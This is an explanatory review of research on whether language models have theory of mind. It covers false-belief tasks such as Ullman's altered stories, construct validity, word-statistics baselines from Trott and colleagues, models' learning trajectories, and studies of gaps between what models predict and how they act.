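In Kosinski's revised tasks, the version with the helpful cousin is very similar to Ullman's version with the trusted friend. GPT-3.5 gave the wrong answer to Ullman's story with a probability of 97%, whereas GPT-4 gave the right answer to Kosinski's 99.6% of the time. Kosinski reports that the models' training data predates September 2021, so neither story should have been in it. GPT-4 may have reasoned better than GPT-3.5. But OpenAI continued to adjust its models after the main training, and Ullman's examples had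 been public since February 2023, so nobody outside the company can rule out that those examples contributed to GPT-4's result.

Hu and colleagues recommend testing models that anyone can download, because nobody can alter a downloaded copy between tests to train away its failures. Test items may still have leaked into the training text, which researchers can check only if the developer publishes that text.

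Even a model that has never seen a test may pass it without the ability the test is meant to measure. Psychologists call this a question of *construct validity*. A test has construct validity if its scores depend on that ability, and it can be valid in this sense for one kind of test-taker but not for another.

Ullman argues that we can go on trusting false-belief tasks for children while doubting them for machines, just as we can with the mirror test when a robot passes it. He rejects the dilemma that Kosinski's early results seemed to pose, in which either the tasks are valid and the models that pass them have theory of mind, or the models lack it and psychologists should reconsider what the tasks have been measuring in children.

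Among people, success on one theory-of-mind test predicts success on others, which is part of the reason for trusting any single test. Shapira and colleagues point out that this does not hold for language models, which supports Ullman. In their own results, the same GPT-4 scored 97.5% on one kind of story and zero on another.

People may also find the task hard for a reason that does not apply to a model. A child who knows that the marble is in the box has to suppress that knowledge to answer "basket". According to Strachan and colleagues, the difficult part is reconciling Sally's perspective with one's own, not remembering where she left the marble. A language model has no viewpoint of its own in the room, so it may not have to suppress anything. If they are right, we learn less from a model's pass than from a four-year-old's, even if the model did work out what Sally believes.

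Details of the items can also make a test invalid. For example, a model might pass a multiple-choice test because the right options share more words with the question than the wrong ones do. Researchers can remove such patterns once they know about them, as Kosinski did with word counts and swapped stories.

### Why a low score can mislead

Ullman, too, uses the example of memorised multiplication to defend giving failures extra weight. If a machine answers a hundred questions such as 5 × 5 and 3 × 7 correctly, then fails completely on 213 × 261, we would not credit it with 99% success at multiplication. This is a good reason not to average the scores. But a person who knows how to multiply may also get 213 × 261 wrong without pencil and paper, because the harder question requires the means to carry out the method as well as the method itself.

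The altered stories make extra demands of this kind. To answer the transparent-bag question correctly, a model has to know what transparency is, infer that Sam can see the popcorn, infer that she recognises it, and conclude that she will believe what she sees rather than the label. Only the later steps concern her mind. Hu and colleagues call these extra requirements auxiliary task demands. They warn that as models improve, researchers will need more complicated stories to make them fail, and that these stories will increasingly test memory for long texts, unfamiliar words or physical reasoning.

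Developmental psychologists have faced the same problem. When they made tasks easier in ways unrelated to beliefs, some children who would have failed the usual version showed some grasp of other minds. This is one reason psychologists still disagree about when theory of mind appears.

Ullman's changes were also harder for people than he had assumed. When Strachan and colleagues gave altered stories to 757 people, the participants failed on half of the alterations. The models still did significantly worse, so the stories do show a difference between people and the models of 2023. But Shapira and colleagues go too far when they say that a model lacks theory of mind in general if it fails even one theory-of-mind task, because by that standard many adults lack it too.

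Readers of a written story also assume that the writer mentions things for a reason, whereas a child watching a scene with dolls can ignore whatever seems unimportant. If a story about a transparent bag ends with Sam reading the label, the reader may suspect that the label matters. Hu and colleagues found an item in data from Shapira's group in which a hard drive contains audio files "yet, confusingly," is labeled "video files". The engineer's boss tells her to ignore the label, and the expected answer is that she believes the boss, but the word "confusingly" has already suggested that someone in the story will be confused.

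Shapira and colleagues suggest two related reasons for the models' errors. People rarely write about someone who sees an object and correctly believes it is there, so models may have learned to expect the more surprising continuation. Developers also train chatbots to be cooperative, so chatbots may treat every detail of a prompt as important, including a misleading label.

Sometimes the expected answer is doubtful. In one FANToM conversation, Collin explains his family's New Year's Eve tradition to Elena, who then leaves. Nina comes in later, and Collin greets her as Elena. The benchmark's expected answer is that Collin thinks Nina doesn't know about the tradition, because she was absent when he described it. A model answered that Collin thinks she does know, since he seems to have mistaken her for Elena. This answer was marked wrong, even though it takes Collin's false belief into account.

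### Errors about the bag and errors about Sam

In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024) made targeted changes to Ullman's stories to find out which step models get wrong. Models often failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. Many of the errors disappeared when the story stated such physical implications explicitly. In their account of the 2025 version, Keller and Eisenmann say the errors came largely from how the models represented the physical world, not from an inability to represent beliefs.

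This is the best evidence against concluding from the failures that the models cannot track beliefs, although it does not establish that they represent beliefs. A model that fails with the transparent bag might follow a template and always name the label, or it might track beliefs but fail to infer that Sam recognises the popcorn. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after we add a sentence saying she recognises it, the template passes with a probability of 0.05 and the belief-tracker with a probability of 0.95. A pass would then favour belief-tracking over the template by a factor of 19.

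A third hypothesis, that the model goes by verbal cues, predicts the pass as well as belief-tracking does. The added sentence puts "Sam" and "popcorn" close together, and the model may simply repeat the pairing. A useful control would be a sentence with the same words but a different implication, for instance that Sam's brother recognises the popcorn and doesn't tell her. If the model then goes back to "chocolate" for Sam and answers "popcorn" for her brother, simple word pairing cannot explain its answers.

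Keller and Eisenmann suggest that models make these errors because they have learned about the world only from language and have never seen a transparent bag. This can't be the whole explanation, because text often describes shop windows, jam jars and people looking through glass, and people blind from birth learn what "transparent" implies. It seems more likely that the models had the relevant knowledge but did not apply it in a story that otherwise closely resembled a familiar one.

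### Comparing people and models fairly

In 2020, the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued that comparisons between people and machines should distinguish competence from performance as carefully as comparisons between species do. An animal may fail a task because it can't see the display or doesn't care about the reward. Chimpanzees seemed to understand much more about what others see when they were competing for food than they had in earlier experiments with helpful trainers. Firestone recommended putting human limits on the machine, putting the machine's limits on people, or giving each a version of the task that suits it.

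Some of Firestone's evidence came from pictures designed to fool image-recognition software. Some of these look like meaningless noise to people, but the software confidently labels them as familiar objects. Part of this apparent difference came from how each was allowed to answer. The software has to choose from a fixed list of labels, while a person can say "that's just noise". When Firestone and Zhenglong Zhou asked people to guess which label the software had chosen, they guessed correctly far more often than they would have by chance.

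A person who reads a false-belief story about a transparent bag may reread it, suspect a trick or ask what the question means, whereas GPT-3.5 had to produce the next word at once. A fairer comparison would either let the model reason in writing first or show people the story briefly and demand an instant answer. Strachan and colleagues made the conditions more alike by giving people and models the same written items in sequence. Letting models reason first does not guarantee success, though. In tests by Shapira and colleagues, step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4's score on ToMi, an older benchmark of stories about moved objects, only from 70% to 73%. They also caution that too much guidance in the prompt can reveal the structure of the task.

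Hu and colleagues accept that someone who wants to deploy a model where its mistakes could hurt people may need it to succeed however complicated the situation is. It doesn't matter to that user whether the model misunderstood minds or misunderstood how glass works, but it does matter to a researcher who wants to know whether the model represents beliefs.

Millière and Rathkopf note that, besides the test format and limits on computation, a second mechanism in the same network can hide an ability by competing with the right one. Such competition could explain GPT-4's zeros. The model may have been able to work out what a character can see, but produced the familiar ending because it had been trained on so many stories like Sally and Anne. Researchers can test this by moving the same inference into an unfamiliar plot. For example, a hotel guest might look through the glass door of a locked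 breakfast room, see that the last croissant has gone, and go out to a café. If a model explains her decision correctly but still predicts that John will look in the wrong glass chest, it can make the inference about seeing, and the resemblance to the classic story causes the error. If it fails on both, competition is a much less plausible explanation.

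## How much word statistics can explain

Children learn about minds partly from language, by hearing verbs such as "know" and "believe" and sentences that report what somebody wrongly thought. Some psychologists hold that this helps them understand that a belief can differ from the facts. In *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022) used a language model to find out how much can be learned from exposure to language alone.

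Their model learned from text, without a social life or a built-in concept of belief. If its answers depend on what a character knows, text contains enough information to produce that dependence. If people's answers depend more strongly on what the character knows, people may be using something the model did not get from text. The model is a baseline for how well patterns in text can predict human answers. These patterns can be much more complex than counts of which words occur together, because a modern language model relates every word in a passage to the words before it.

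### The passages and the readers

Trott's team wrote 12 scenarios. In one, Sean puts a book in a box and Anna moves it to a basket. The passage ends with an unfinished sentence about Sean, and the missing word is "box" or "basket". Each scenario has 16 versions, which vary four things:

- Sean is away when Anna moves the book, or he watches her do it.
- The last sentence begins "Sean thinks the book is in the" or "Sean goes to get the book from the".
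- The passage mentions the old place first, or the new place first.
- The most recent mention is of the old place, or of the new place.

The 192 passages each mention both places twice. A model that followed the simplest story template and always chose the old place would score 50%, as would one that always chose the place mentioned first or last. A rule tied to particular phrases could still succeed, for example by linking "watches" with the new place and "while he is away" with the old one.

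It is easier to rule out that the models recalled the passages from their training data. The researchers wrote the passages for the study. Kouwenhoven and colleagues, who later used the same set, searched the published training data of two model families, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, and found web pages about the dataset but none of the passages.

For comparison, 1,156 people each read one passage online and typed the missing word. They then answered two questions about where the object really was at the start and at the end. The researchers excluded 513 people who got either question wrong and 30 others, which left 613. Of these, 82.7% completed their passage correctly.

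The exclusions raised the human score. Accuracy was only 73.1% in a further analysis that kept everyone who had named one of the two places. Three quarters of the wrong answers to the check questions named neither place, so many of the excluded people had probably not read the passage. Excluding them seems right, but it means the human score describes only attentive readers.

### Log odds

To compare the probabilities that a model gives to the two places, researchers use log odds:

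log odds = log2 (probability of the old place ÷ probability of the new place)

Suppose a model gives "box", the old place, a probability of 0.6 and "basket" a probability of 0.3. The ratio is 2, so the log odds are log2 of 2, which is 1. If the probabilities were swapped, the log odds would be −1, and if they were equal, 0. A positive number means that the model gives the old place the higher probability, and each extra unit doubles the ratio.

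Log odds can show an effect that an accuracy score misses. For example, a model's log odds might average 3 when Sean missed the move and 1 when he saw it. The model would favour the box in both cases and be right only half the time, even though Sean's knowledge affects its probabilities. Trott's team calls a model sensitive if its log odds shift reliably with the character's knowledge, after allowing for the wording and the order of mention.

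### Results from 41 models

The 2022 study relied mainly on one model, which scored 74.5%. That model was a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI has since withdrawn. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 models that anyone can download on the same passages and compared them with the same 613 people.

Fourteen of the 41 models were sensitive to what the character knew. The best accuracy was again 74.5%, from versions of OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). Mean accuracy was 56.4%, not far above chance. Models with ten times as many parameters scored about 8 percentage points higher on average. Rephrasing the unfinished sentence as a question raised the mean score of the instruction-trained models from 59.4% to 62%, but did not help the best ones.

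Half the passages involve a false belief and half a true one, so accuracy also measures how strongly the character's knowledge affects the answers. People scored 82.7%, which means they named the old place about 65 percentage points more often when the character had missed the move than when the character had seen it. The difference was 49 points for the best models and 13 for the average model.

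A model with a lower score could still explain human answers if its log odds rose and fell from passage to passage as people's answers did. The researchers tested this for each model by comparing two formulas:

1. The first predicts whether a person will name the old place from the model's log odds for that passage, the wording and the order of mention.
2. The second uses all of this and also whether the character saw the move.

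If the log odds already reflected everything about the character's knowledge that affects people's answers, the second formula would predict those answers little better than the first. Suppose instead that a model's log odds are 1 for each of two passages that differ only in whether Sean saw the move, but 85% of people name the old place for one passage and 20% for the other. Only the second formula can predict this difference, because the first makes the same prediction whenever the log odds are the same.

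The test statistic is twice the difference between the log probabilities that the two formulas give to the actual answers. If the extra fact were irrelevant, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only about one time in twenty. It ranged from 123.6 to 195.4 across the 41 models, so no model fully accounted for the effect of the character's knowledge on people's answers.

This is strong evidence that the model's log odds don't fully explain people's answers, but not that the rest couldn't be learned from text. One network's log odds are an imperfect estimate of the patterns in text. If the estimate is poor, adding the character's knowledge will improve the predictions even if people rely entirely on those patterns. The best model's log odds explained 26% of the variation in human answers between passages. Some of the remaining variation must be chance, since only about three people read each passage.

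### The effect of "thinks"

Kouwenhoven's team found that the word "thinks" pushes a model towards answering with the object's old location, an effect Trott's team had already noticed in GPT-3. In 2026, Trott's team looked for the same effect in people.

People were more likely to name the old place after "Sean thinks" than after "Sean goes to get", with odds about 2.8 times as high. Someone who would name it half the time after "goes to get" would name it 73% of the time after "thinks". For the median model, the odds were 2.9 times as high, and the effect was larger in people than in about half the models.

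Speakers tend to use "thinks" for beliefs they doubt, so a model could learn the association from text. Trott and colleagues conclude that patterns in text could account for the verb's average effect on people but not for the effect of what the character knows. The same models and readers produced both results, so the difference can't be explained by the models responding more weakly than people to everything in a passage. That would have made their verb effect too small as well.

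However, the match depends on which models are in the sample. Larger models tended to show a stronger verb effect, so a sample with more of them would make the human effect look small by comparison. The match also doesn't show that people rely on a learned association. A reader might infer from the writer's choice of "thinks" over "knows" that the writer considers Sean mistaken. That reader would be reasoning about the writer's mind, but could give the same answer as a model that had learned only the association.

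### What models learn first

The developers of OLMo 2 and Pythia, an older model family, have released copies of their models saved at many points during training. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) uses these copies to track how performance on the 192 passages develops.

Performance depended on both model size and the amount of training text. The Pythia models, trained on about 300 billion tokens, stayed near chance at every size up to 12 billion parameters. The OLMo 2 models were trained on about 4 to 5 trillion tokens. The 1-billion-parameter model also stayed near chance, while the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models improved, but only late in the main phase of training.

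Kouwenhoven's team found that the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model passed 80% on a grammar test within 25 billion tokens of training, but needed at least 300 billion to stay above chance on the false-belief passages.

Rivière and colleagues also tested whether the models could follow the events. They replaced the question about belief with four simpler ones: where the object was at the start, where it was at the end, who first put it away and who moved it. Before the 13-billion-parameter model improved on the false-belief passages, it had generally learned to identify where the object was and who had moved it.

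This order of learning fits both reasoning about beliefs and following a story template. A system that works out beliefs from events would have to learn in this order, but a system that follows a template also needs to identify the old place and the new one.

The model's mistakes are more revealing. In one scenario, David stores wine in the garage and Marta moves it to the fridge, so she knows where it is. Yet the 13-billion-parameter model tended to give "garage" a higher probability than "fridge" after "Marta thinks the wine is in the". GPT-3.5 had made the same mistake in one of Ullman's altered stories.

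The verb alone could explain part of this error, since "thinks" makes the old place a more likely answer for any character. It can't explain why the model's answer about Marta also depended on David. When David had missed the move, the answer about Marta shifted towards the garage too, as if the model represented that someone in the story was mistaken but not who. The model was also bad at identifying who had first put the object away, and tended to name the character who moved it.

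A mental model has to keep David's belief separate from Marta's. These errors are therefore better evidence than a low average score would be that this network did not use a mental model, at least for the questions about Marta. The network might still represent David's belief correctly but fail to apply the same computation to Marta, perhaps because questions about such stories are rarely about the person who moved the object.

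Late in training, the same model suddenly improved on false-belief passages that ended with "goes to get" and got worse on true-belief passages that ended with "thinks". Both changes could come from a growing preference for the old place, which would look like progress to anyone who tested only false beliefs. Accuracy figures from Kouwenhoven and colleagues help to separate this preference from sensitivity to knowledge. Converted into how often each OLMo 2 model chose the old place at the end of its initial training, they are:

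| Parameters | "Thinks", character missed the move | "Thinks", character saw the move | "Goes to get", character missed the move | "Goes to get", character saw the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 29% | 25% | 25% | 23% |
| 7 billion | 56% | 31% | 4% | 0% |
| 13 billion | 94% | 81% | 54% | 10% |
| 32 billion | 98% | 65% | 83% | 25% |

The two largest models chose the old place much more often than the smaller ones, even when the character had seen the move. This is why Kouwenhoven's team reports that larger models do better on false beliefs and worse on true ones. But the effect of the character's knowledge also grew with size. Averaged over the two wordings, the models chose the old place more often when the character had missed the move than when the character had seen it, by 3, 15, 28 and 46 percentage points from the smallest model to the largest.

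### Results from larger models

These models are small by current standards, but Trott's team also tested seven larger ones, with up to 72 billion parameters. All seven were sensitive to the character's knowledge and scored between 57.8% and 73.4%. None of them, even the largest, fully accounted for the human effect.

Much stronger models can outperform people on related tasks. In *ToM4AI 2026*, a collection edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), Nutchanon Yongsatianchot reports an experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5. A girl puts an object in the blue one of four containers and leaves. Her sister then moves the object to another container and rearranges all four. The model has to estimate how likely the girl is to look first in each container.

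Susan Birch and Paul Bloom gave adults a similar task in 2007. Adults who knew which container really held the object gave that container too high a probability, an error called the curse of knowledge. GPT-5 gave the blue container a probability of almost 100%, whatever it was told about the object's new location. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did worse.

GPT-5 therefore differed from people by being more accurate. Using its log odds to predict human answers on this task would also leave human error unexplained. A model can thus fail to predict people's answers even when it works out what a character believes.

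*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six models and 40 people could give characters particular true or false beliefs by moving objects and sending the characters in and out of rooms. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of the tasks and was the only model to outperform the human participants. Its success rate varied more than theirs between settings such as a hospital and a wedding reception, although the underlying tasks were the same.

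Some of the progress may come from letting models reason in writing before they answer. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) found that models trained to do this coped better with changes in wording and with altered stories. They attribute the gain to more reliable problem-solving rather than a new way of reasoning about minds. By contrast, Kouwenhoven's team found that reasoning training made models more dependent on the verb, but they measured the probability of the next word, which gave the models no chance to reason first.

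These results don't extend the word-statistics baseline to the strongest models, because the tasks were different and nobody made the statistical comparison with people. Such models would also make a poor baseline, because their developers train them on human preferences and problem solving as well as text prediction, and often keep the details secret. A high score from GPT-5 shows what that mixture of training can produce, but not how much of the score came from learning to predict text.

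### From the gap to a mental model

People's advantage over the open models does not show that people use a mental model. People have spent their lives watching others look for keys and phones, and may have learned that people search where they last saw a thing. That would be behaviour-reading, as sceptics proposed for chimpanzees. Trott's team mentions physical experience, social interaction and innate constraints as possible sources of the advantage. Or people may simply keep better track of who did what in a story than the models do.

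Closing the gap also would not show that the models lack a mental model, because the baseline measures what can be learned from text, regardless of how a network arrives at its answers. A network may, for example, have learned from text to represent Sean's belief and desire.

Even if a model's answers matched people's perfectly, that would not show that people do what the model does. Trott and colleagues point out that people might use innate abilities to produce behaviour that models learn to imitate from text. GPT-3 also trained on more than 200 billion words, roughly 2,000 times as many as a child hears by the age of ten, so a child might not be able to learn the same thing from language alone.

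Some people would accept a model's success as evidence that it reasons about beliefs, as readily as they accept an infant's. Others rule out in advance that a system without a body or a social life could reason about beliefs. Trott's team describes both positions and endorses neither. More accurate scores will not settle this disagreement, because people who hold the second position would not count any behaviour as evidence.

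For anyone open to changing their view, the baseline is still useful for choosing questions. The smallest OLMo 2 model barely responded to what characters knew, so its score on a new set of stories would roughly show how far simple text patterns can go. A stronger model's success on those stories would be weak evidence that it reasons about minds if the smallest model also did well, and better evidence if the smallest model failed, particularly on questions like the one about Marta, where a preference for the old place leads to the wrong answer.

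## Whether a model's answers and actions are consistent with each other

Researchers can compare a model's answers with each other, as well as with the correct answers (as in a false-belief test) or with people's answers (as in the word-statistics baseline). A model that uses a single causal account of how beliefs and desires lead to actions should give matching answers to two puzzles that differ only in their details. If it infers a mental state from an action, it should also predict the same action from that mental state.

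A model could have a strange theory of how minds work, often disagree with people and still pass a consistency test, because the test doesn't use human answers as the standard. Passing also makes some rival explanations less likely. For example, a template for stories about hidden objects wouldn't explain why a model answers in the same way about film screenings.

### The same puzzle in two settings

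Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on an imaginary world small enough that they could test every case. A character, Jason, stands in the corner of a room beside a closed box, and a covered basket is about 50 steps away in the opposite corner. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. Jason can't see inside, but he has a belief about what each container holds, and he likes either one fruit or both. GPT-4o had to say which container he would open, and the researchers recorded the probabilities it gave to "box" and "basket".

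There are nine possible combinations of contents, nine of beliefs and three of desires, and the researchers tested all 243 resulting descriptions. Jason doesn't know the actual contents, so they should not affect the prediction. The descriptions therefore amount to only 27 different problems, each in nine versions with the same answer.

The researchers compared GPT-4o's answers with those of six rule-based programs. The full program, HumanToM, uses Jason's beliefs, his desires and the effort of the walk to predict which container he would choose. The others leave out one or more of these. DesireCost leaves out beliefs, and Cost uses only effort, so it always predicts the box. GPT-4o's answers were closest to HumanToM's.

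However, "box" is the right answer in 85% of cases. Jason has a reason to cross the room in only 36 combinations, where he thinks that the box holds nothing but a fruit he dislikes and that the basket holds one he likes. A system that always answers "box" therefore scores well without representing anything about Jason. GPT-4o agreed less with Cost than with HumanToM, so it must have predicted that Jason would cross the room in at least some of those 36 combinations.

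The second world is a foreign film festival. One film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, and each lasts two hours, so the character can't see both. Each film is action, romance or a mixture. The character has beliefs about each film and likes one genre or both. Every combination matches one in the first world, with the wait for a film replacing the walk. GPT-4o again agreed most with HumanToM, though less closely than in the first world, and second most with DesireCost.

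Muchovej and colleagues also had GPT-4o reason backwards in both worlds, from an action to the beliefs or desires behind it. They then measured the correlation between its answers in the two worlds, where 1 would mean a perfect match and 0 would mean no relation.

| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between the worlds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The action | 0.48 | 0.41 to 0.56 |
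| The beliefs | 0.78 | 0.68 to 0.85 |
| The desires | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.27 |
| The beliefs and desires together | 0.39 | 0.20 to 0.57 |

The correlation of 0.48 for actions doesn't rule out that GPT-4o applies the same model in both worlds. Suppose a system applies one correct model in both worlds but makes a random error in one case in ten. Its answers in the two worlds would have a correlation of only about 0.47, because "box" is nearly always right, so the correct answers vary little. GPT-4o's errors may not be random, however.

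The correlation for beliefs may overstate how well GPT-4o infers beliefs from actions. When the model had to infer Jason's beliefs, the prompt stated what the containers really held. A system that assumed Jason was right about the contents would give matching answers in both worlds without inferring anything from his action.

The low correlation for desires is the hardest result to reconcile with a single theory. Different expectations about the two worlds can't explain a correlation of 0.18. GPT-4o might expect most people to like both fruits but not both genres, and a consistent reasoner would then draw different conclusions in the two worlds, but its estimates would shift in the same direction and most would stay in the same order. The correlation may be low partly because many of the actions reveal little about desires. If Jason thinks both containers hold both fruits and opens the nearer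 one, he could have any of the three sets of desires, and irrelevant details may then determine the model's estimate.

### From an action back to its causes

The two-way test is easiest to follow with invented numbers. A model reads that Jason thinks the box holds apples and the basket holds oranges. It gives a probability of 0.9 that he will open the basket if he dislikes apples, and 0.1 if he likes them. In a separate prompt, it reads that he opened the basket, and it has to estimate the probability that he dislikes apples. If it considers the two possibilities equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule determines the answer:

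(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

If the model answers 0.4, it isn't using the same account in both directions, whether or not people would agree with the 0.9 and 0.1 it started from.

The consistent answer depends on the prior probabilities. If the model assumes that only one person in five dislikes apples, the consistent answer is 0.18 ÷ 0.26, or about 0.69. A tester therefore has to know what the model assumes before treating 0.69 as a mistake.

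Muchovej and colleagues used two measures of consistency. For the stricter one, they applied Bayes' rule to GPT-4o's action predictions and compared the result with the mental states it inferred directly. For the looser one, they required only that an inferred mental state, when put back into the prompt, lead GPT-4o to predict the original action. In their example, a character who believes the later film is a romance goes to it, and the model infers that the character likes action films. This odd inference passes the looser measure if the model also predicts that someone with this taste and belief would go to the later film.

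GPT-4o did not reach a near-perfect score on either measure in either world. The researchers conclude that its action predictions are "unrelated" to its inferences about mental states. That conclusion is too strong, because two sets of answers can be related without matching perfectly.

A perfect score on the looser measure may not be possible. The prompts about desires pair every combination of beliefs with both actions. In five of the nine combinations of beliefs, no set of desires would give Jason a reason to cross the room, so if he crosses it, no answer can explain why. These cases make up 28% of the prompts about desires. If they count towards the score, a system that follows HumanToM exactly can get at most 72%, while one that always predicts "box" gets 50%.

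The study tested only the May 2024 version of GPT-4o and had it answer without first reasoning in writing. Muchovej and colleagues expected other models to perform similarly. Nobody seems to have published a repeat with a newer model, and newer models do much better on other tests of theory of mind.

### Predicting a partner and responding to one

A model may also describe someone correctly but fail to act on the description. *Position* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, distinguishes "literal" theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, from "functional" theory of mind, the ability to adapt to them. It argues that we can't assume language models will use their predictions about a partner, although we assume that people will.

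In the paper's simplest experiment, a language model played 100 rounds of Rock, Paper, Scissors against a partner that always made the same move. The model gained one point for a win, lost one for a loss, and scored zero for a draw. The researchers separately prompted the model to predict the partner's next move. They measured how far the model's average score per round fell short of the best possible score, and how far it would have fallen short if the model had acted on its predictions.

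| Player | Correct predictions | Actual shortfall | Shortfall if it had used its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.857 | 0.119 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.542 | 0.050 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled 32B | 63.7% | 0.074 | 0.544 |
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.083 | 0.039 |

Llama 2 predicted its partner correctly more than 90% of the time but played only slightly better than random play, which would fall short by 1 point.

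The accurate predictions are weak evidence of a mental model, because after a long run of "Rock", a system trained to continue text will predict another "Rock" without considering anyone's beliefs or desires. The poor play is equally weak evidence against one. When the researchers told another model, Llama 3 70B, its partner's next move and what each outcome was worth, it still fell short by 0.238 points per round. It had nothing left to work out about its partner, so the difficulty was in choosing a reply. Riemer and colleagues attribute this to trouble reasoning over a long history of moves.

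Playing well doesn't require a mental model either. The simple learning program kept a table of past results and outperformed nearly all the language models. The researchers accept this because they define functional theory of mind by what a system achieves, not how.

DeepSeek-R1 Distilled, which was trained to reason before answering, showed the opposite pattern. It usually chose the winning move but was much worse at predicting its partner's move when asked. It lost this advantage in a version of Rock, Paper, Scissors against a partner whose moves depended on its own earlier ones, where it fell short by 0.906 points per round.

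### Knowing what someone knows and acting on it

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests for the same kind of gap with 1,147 short stories. In one, a can of Pringles in a supermarket contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up and walks to the cashier. The model is asked whether Mary is likely to be aware of the mould, whether she will pay or report it, and, if she pays, whether that is reasonable.

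GPT-5 answered 98.5% of the awareness questions correctly, but only 64.4% of those about behaviour and 40.0% of those about whether the behaviour was reasonable. Guessing would get 50%. In another story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control, as if the neighbour knew about the snake.

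When the researchers put Claude 3.5 Sonnet's own answer about awareness back into the prompt, its score on behaviour rose from 67.0% to 96.9% and its score on reasonableness from 24.9% to 84.1%. The model could evidently infer Mary's behaviour from her ignorance, but often did not do so without this reminder. GPT-4o improved less, reaching only 42.2% on reasonableness.

The design of the test may exaggerate the gap. In every story the character is unaware of the key fact, so the right answer about awareness is always "no" and the right answer about reasonableness is always "yes". A model that tends to answer "no" would do well on the awareness question and badly on the reasonableness question. Training that makes models cautious could lead them to choose the answer in which Mary reports the mould, whether or not she knows about it. A second set of stories, in which Mary has already seen the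 mould, would show how much of the gap comes from these tendencies.

*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) describes an experiment in which models had to act on what others knew instead of predicting what they would do. The model plays a text game with one teammate against two opponents. Players enter and leave a room while others move objects between containers. The model then learns which player will have to name the contents of a certain container, for one point. It can tell or ask a player something, which loses half a point, or pass, which loses nothing. For example, it should tell a teammate about a change they missed, but pass if the teammate already knows.

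Ackerman tested 28 models and ten people. Without written reasoning, models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance, while the best recent ones did as well as people on tasks about what other players knew or believed. Ackerman located where the errors arose by running two controls on a slightly varying group of the more capable models. In one, the models answered direct questions about who knew what. In the other, they chose an action after reading a list of what each player knew or believed.

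| Whose knowledge mattered | Correct actions | Correct answers to direct questions | Correct actions with the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teammate's | 89.3% | 95.0% | 98.1% |
| The model's own | 53.2% | 61.5% | 91.9% |

The models' scores for answers and actions differed little when they had to track what the teammate knew. Both scores were poor when they had to track their own knowledge. After leaving the room, the models tended to answer and act as if nothing had changed. Some reached human level when they could reason in writing first.

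In a third task, the right action depended on whether the teammate's belief was true or false. The models chose it 64.3% of the time, but when the teammate was mistaken, they could name the object the teammate believed was in the container 99.7% of the time. The gap seems much larger here, but the two figures cover different cases. The direct question was only about teammates who were wrong, while a typical error was to tell a teammate who was already right. Claude Opus 4.6 paid to tell its teammate about an orange that the teammate had seen go into the bag. When it reasoned first, it noticed this and passed. A habit of offering information could produce such errors even in a model that tracks beliefs correctly.

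The seven weakest models correctly answered 86.4% of direct questions about the teammate's knowledge but chose the right action only 44.0% of the time. The list raised this only to 51.7%, so their main difficulty was deciding what to do with the information.

Ackerman also made the scenarios longer in two ways. Adding events that changed nobody's knowledge had little effect on the models that did well without reasoning, but adding changes in what players knew or believed lowered those models' scores. This suggests that the models were keeping track of who knew what, which they would not need to do if they were relying on a simple verbal cue. However, general-purpose tracking would also explain the result.

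Smaller models may struggle to act on any belief. In *Belief Without Behavior*, Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf (2026) tested 11 models that process both images and text, each with at most 15 billion parameters. One agent knew which of two boxes held a reward and had to guide or mislead another through speech, movement, gaze and facial expression. Instructing the agent to take the other's beliefs into account did not reliably change its behaviour in the expected way. The researchers' own system, which had an explicit module for reasoning about minds, succeeded, so the task was possible. But most of the 11 models couldn't produce coherent movements and glances, so their failure is weak evidence about whether they represented the other agent's beliefs.

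### Whether one belief explains many responses

The same question arises for a model's beliefs about its own situation. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a small OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, find its way through a maze described in text. They give three examples in which the model chose to go in a direction that it correctly reported, in a separate prompt, was blocked by a wall. The examples don't show how often this happens. Over 3,194 decisions, the researchers also estimated the model's beliefs and preferences, and how much it lost by not choosing the move that those beliefs and preferences favoured. This loss was about two fifths smaller when the model reasoned before choosing.

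Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, found a similar gap in games with hidden information, including a form of poker. They estimated three models' beliefs from the models' internal activity and calculated that acting optimally on these beliefs would have improved the results in about 95% of games. When they wrote the beliefs into the prompt, the models' choices followed those beliefs more closely, but the models' results did not consistently improve.

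Stronger models seem to be more consistent. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) checked whether models' medical decisions reflected information that their stated probabilities left out. This would be the case if a model gave many patients the same 30% probability of having a disease, but the patients it chose to test were ill more often than the rest. The researchers found such discrepancies, but they were small for the strongest models.

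A system that gives random probabilities and makes random decisions would pass this check, because its decisions contain no information. Yamin and colleagues therefore also require decisions to shift in a consistent direction as the stated probability rises. They prove that when a system meets both conditions, a nearly rational agent with the stated beliefs could have made the same decisions, though this does not show that the system works like such an agent.

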